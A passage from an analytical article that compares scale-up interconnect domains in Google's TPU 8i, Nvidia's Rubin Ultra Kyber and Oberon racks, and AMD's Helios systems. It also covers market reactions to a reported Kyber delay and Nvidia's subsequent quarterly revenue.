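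Google's system is the best documented. Gupta and Mugazambi announced it on 22 April 2026 and said it has up to 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* lists a link speed of 19.2 terabits per second per chip, or 2.4 terabytes per second. That is two-thirds of NVLink's speed on Rubin if Google's figure, like Nvidia's, counts both directions.

| System | Chips in one domain | Link speed per chip, both directions | Date |
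|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin Ultra in Oberon | 72 | 3.6 TB/s expected | 2027 |
| Rubin Ultra in Kyber | 144 | 3.6 TB/s expected | second half of 2027 as announced, 2028 according to SemiAnalysis |
| AMD Helios with MI455X | 72 | 3.6 TB/s | launched July 2026 |
| AMD Helios 500 with MI500 | "larger" according to AMD, 256 in the 2025 leak | not announced | 2027 |
| Google TPU 8i | up to 1,152, with 1,024 active | probably 2.4 TB/s | announced April 2026 |

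On a simple count, the claim is right about Google and probably right about AMD, but the delay has little to do with it. Google's domain would be about seven times as large as Kyber's even if Kyber arrived on time, and the leaked AMD system's would be 78% larger. xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* notes that Google's inference domain grew 4.5-fold to 1,152 chips, so the previous one had 256 and was also larger than Kyber's. A delay mostly hurts Nvidia by leaving Rubin Ultra level with Helios, a rack AMD was already selling in 2026.

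AMD also has to deliver on time. Burke points out that optical links at MI500's scale would bring manufacturing difficulties AMD has not faced in volume. Nvidia's troubles with optical NVLink suggest that these difficulties could be serious. A domain spread over three racks would also raise some of the same objections as NVL72x2, such as shared faults and repairs that affect several cabinets, although placing the racks side by side would leave the rear accessible. Tom's Hardware expected volume production of MI500 systems in 2028 even on the leaked schedule. If both forecasts are right, AMD's large system and Kyber would become widely available at about the same time.

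### Why 1,024 chips need not beat 144

Google rates the TPU 8i at 10.1 petaflops of FP4 compute, so 1,024 of them provide 10.3 exaflops. Nvidia's original Kyber, with four-die GPUs, was meant to provide 14.4 exaflops from about a seventh as many packages. Google's full domain has more memory bandwidth, at 8.8 petabytes per second compared with 4.6 for that Kyber, and inference often depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

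Even the compute comparison is uncertain, because companies count peak speed differently. Burke says Nvidia's 3.6 exaflops for the Rubin rack is a sparse figure, which counts calculations the chip can skip. AMD claims a 15% lead for its 2.9-exaflop Helios by using Nvidia's dense figure, which leaves those calculations out and must therefore be about 2.5 exaflops. If Nvidia's Kyber figure is inflated in the same proportion, the original Kyber and Google's 1,024 chips would have almost exactly the same peak speed.

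The way the chips connect matters at least as much. In Kyber, any GPU can reach any other through one switch chip at its full NVLink speed. In Boardfly, four chips on a tray form a ring, copper cables join eight trays into a group, and optical switches join 36 groups. A message may need up to seven hops. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate a maximum of 16 for a torus of the same size, and they credit the change with cutting latency by up to 50% for communication-heavy work. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) quotes Amin Vahdat, who runs AI infrastructure at Google, as saying that the old layout "didn't support latency, it supported throughput".

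Bandwidth between groups is much scarcer than one would expect from the headline figure. Each tray has 16 links to other trays, 11 of them within its group, so its four chips share five links to other groups. Each chip has six links in all, including two in the ring. If every link runs at the same speed, only about a fifth of a chip's bandwidth can leave the group, or roughly 0.25 terabytes per second in each direction. That is one-seventh of what a Kyber GPU could send to any other GPU in its domain, and barely more than the 0.2 terabytes per second a Rubin GPU can send over the ordinary network between racks.

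So a model that spread its experts evenly across all 1,024 chips would run into this limit quickly. Google has good ways around it. Software can keep most of the traffic within a group, and xpu.pub expects Google to dedicate chips to particular parts of a neural network. Each TPU also does about a fifth of the arithmetic of a Rubin GPU, so it needs less data to stay busy. The figures 1,024 and 144 refer to quite different kinds of network, and you can't predict how many tokens a second a customer will get from either figure alone.

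Helios matches Oberon in GPU count and link bandwidth, but Shilov (2026), in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*, warned that Ethernet's drawbacks could hurt Helios's performance. AMD, however, claims that Helios delivers up to 30% more tokens per dollar than the Rubin rack from a domain of the same size. That figure comes from AMD's own modelling, and Burke doubted that customers would see exactly that advantage. He thought memory was the most defensible part of AMD's case, since Helios has 31 terabytes and the Rubin rack has 20.7. Buyers often care more about cost than domain size. SemiAnalysis advertised up to 50% better performance per dollar for Google's older TPU, which it had tested against Nvidia's B200 and B300.

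### Share prices on 6 July

Investors reacted to the report within hours. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists the largest falls in Asia that Monday:

| Company | Market | Fall on 6 July | Gain in 2026 before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingboard Laminates | Hong Kong | 18% | more than 470% |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | South Korea | 11% | more than 600% |
| Elite Material | Taiwan | 10% | not given |
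| Ibiden | Japan | up to 10% | not given |

Ibiden makes circuit boards, and Nvidia is its largest customer, according to The Decoder. Kingboard and Elite Material make laminates. None of the reports establishes that any of these companies had a contract for Kyber's midplane.

Gary Tan of Allspring Global Investments attributed the falls mostly to profit-taking and said a Kyber delay need not mean less spending on AI. Profit-taking is a plausible explanation given the earlier gains, as Kingboard was still worth more than four and a half times its value at the start of the year even after losing 18% in a day. Shawn Oh of NH Investment & Securities gave more weight to the news itself, which he said was creating "a wider competitive window for alternative AI platforms".

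The size of the falls supports Tan. If investors discount future profits by 10% a year, postponing a profit by one year reduces its present value by about 9%. A one-year delay should therefore have taken only about 9% off the value of even a company that expected all its future profits to come from Kyber, and these companies sell to many other customers. Investors must either have feared that some of the sales would never happen, or have been looking for a reason to sell shares. Samsung's results gave them another reason the next day, when AI shares fell more widely and the memory maker SK Hynix lost 6% (Morningstar, *Global AI Stocks Tumble as Samsung Electronics Results Prompt Tech Pullback*, 2026).

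Nvidia's own share price hardly changed. Quartz reported a fall of less than 0.1% before the American market opened, and Raghunath (2026) wrote in *Nvidia Delays Next-Generation Kyber Server Architecture* that the stock "barely moved" on the day.

That difference makes sense even if the report was true. Nvidia can sell two Oberon racks to a customer who wanted one Kyber, and keep the revenue from 144 GPUs. The midplane supplier would have no substitute to sell, because Oberon uses cables instead. According to The Next Web, SemiAnalysis itself forecasts that Nvidia's data-centre compute revenue will be 20% above Wall Street's forecast for the second half of the fiscal year ending in January 2027.

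Neither reaction is evidence about the midplane. The investors who sold Kingboard and those who kept Nvidia had all read the same six posts.

### A limited impact?

Taiwanese supply-chain sources thought a delay would barely affect Nvidia's roadmap or market position, a view similar to that of its shareholders. Tu (2026) reported the sources' assessment for DIGITIMES in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, but saw a larger lesson in how hard it still is to scale up the next generation of AI infrastructure.

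Nvidia's results four months later fit that assessment. On 17 November Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, up 103% from a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it. Vera Rubin, in its first quarter on sale, brought in about $20 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), roughly a sixth of the total. Customers were not holding back orders to wait for Kyber, and rivals had not yet used their opening to take much business from Nvidia.

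Google, however, used the time to announce two more systems on 9 November, making four in a year (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Any loss of customers would take a while to appear in Nvidia's accounts, because the big buyers choose their hardware far in advance.

The sales figures cannot show whether Kyber is late. Vera Rubin ships in Oberon racks, and Nvidia had never planned to sell a Kyber rack before July 2027, eight months after the quarter ended, so Kyber revenue would have been zero regardless of the board's condition.
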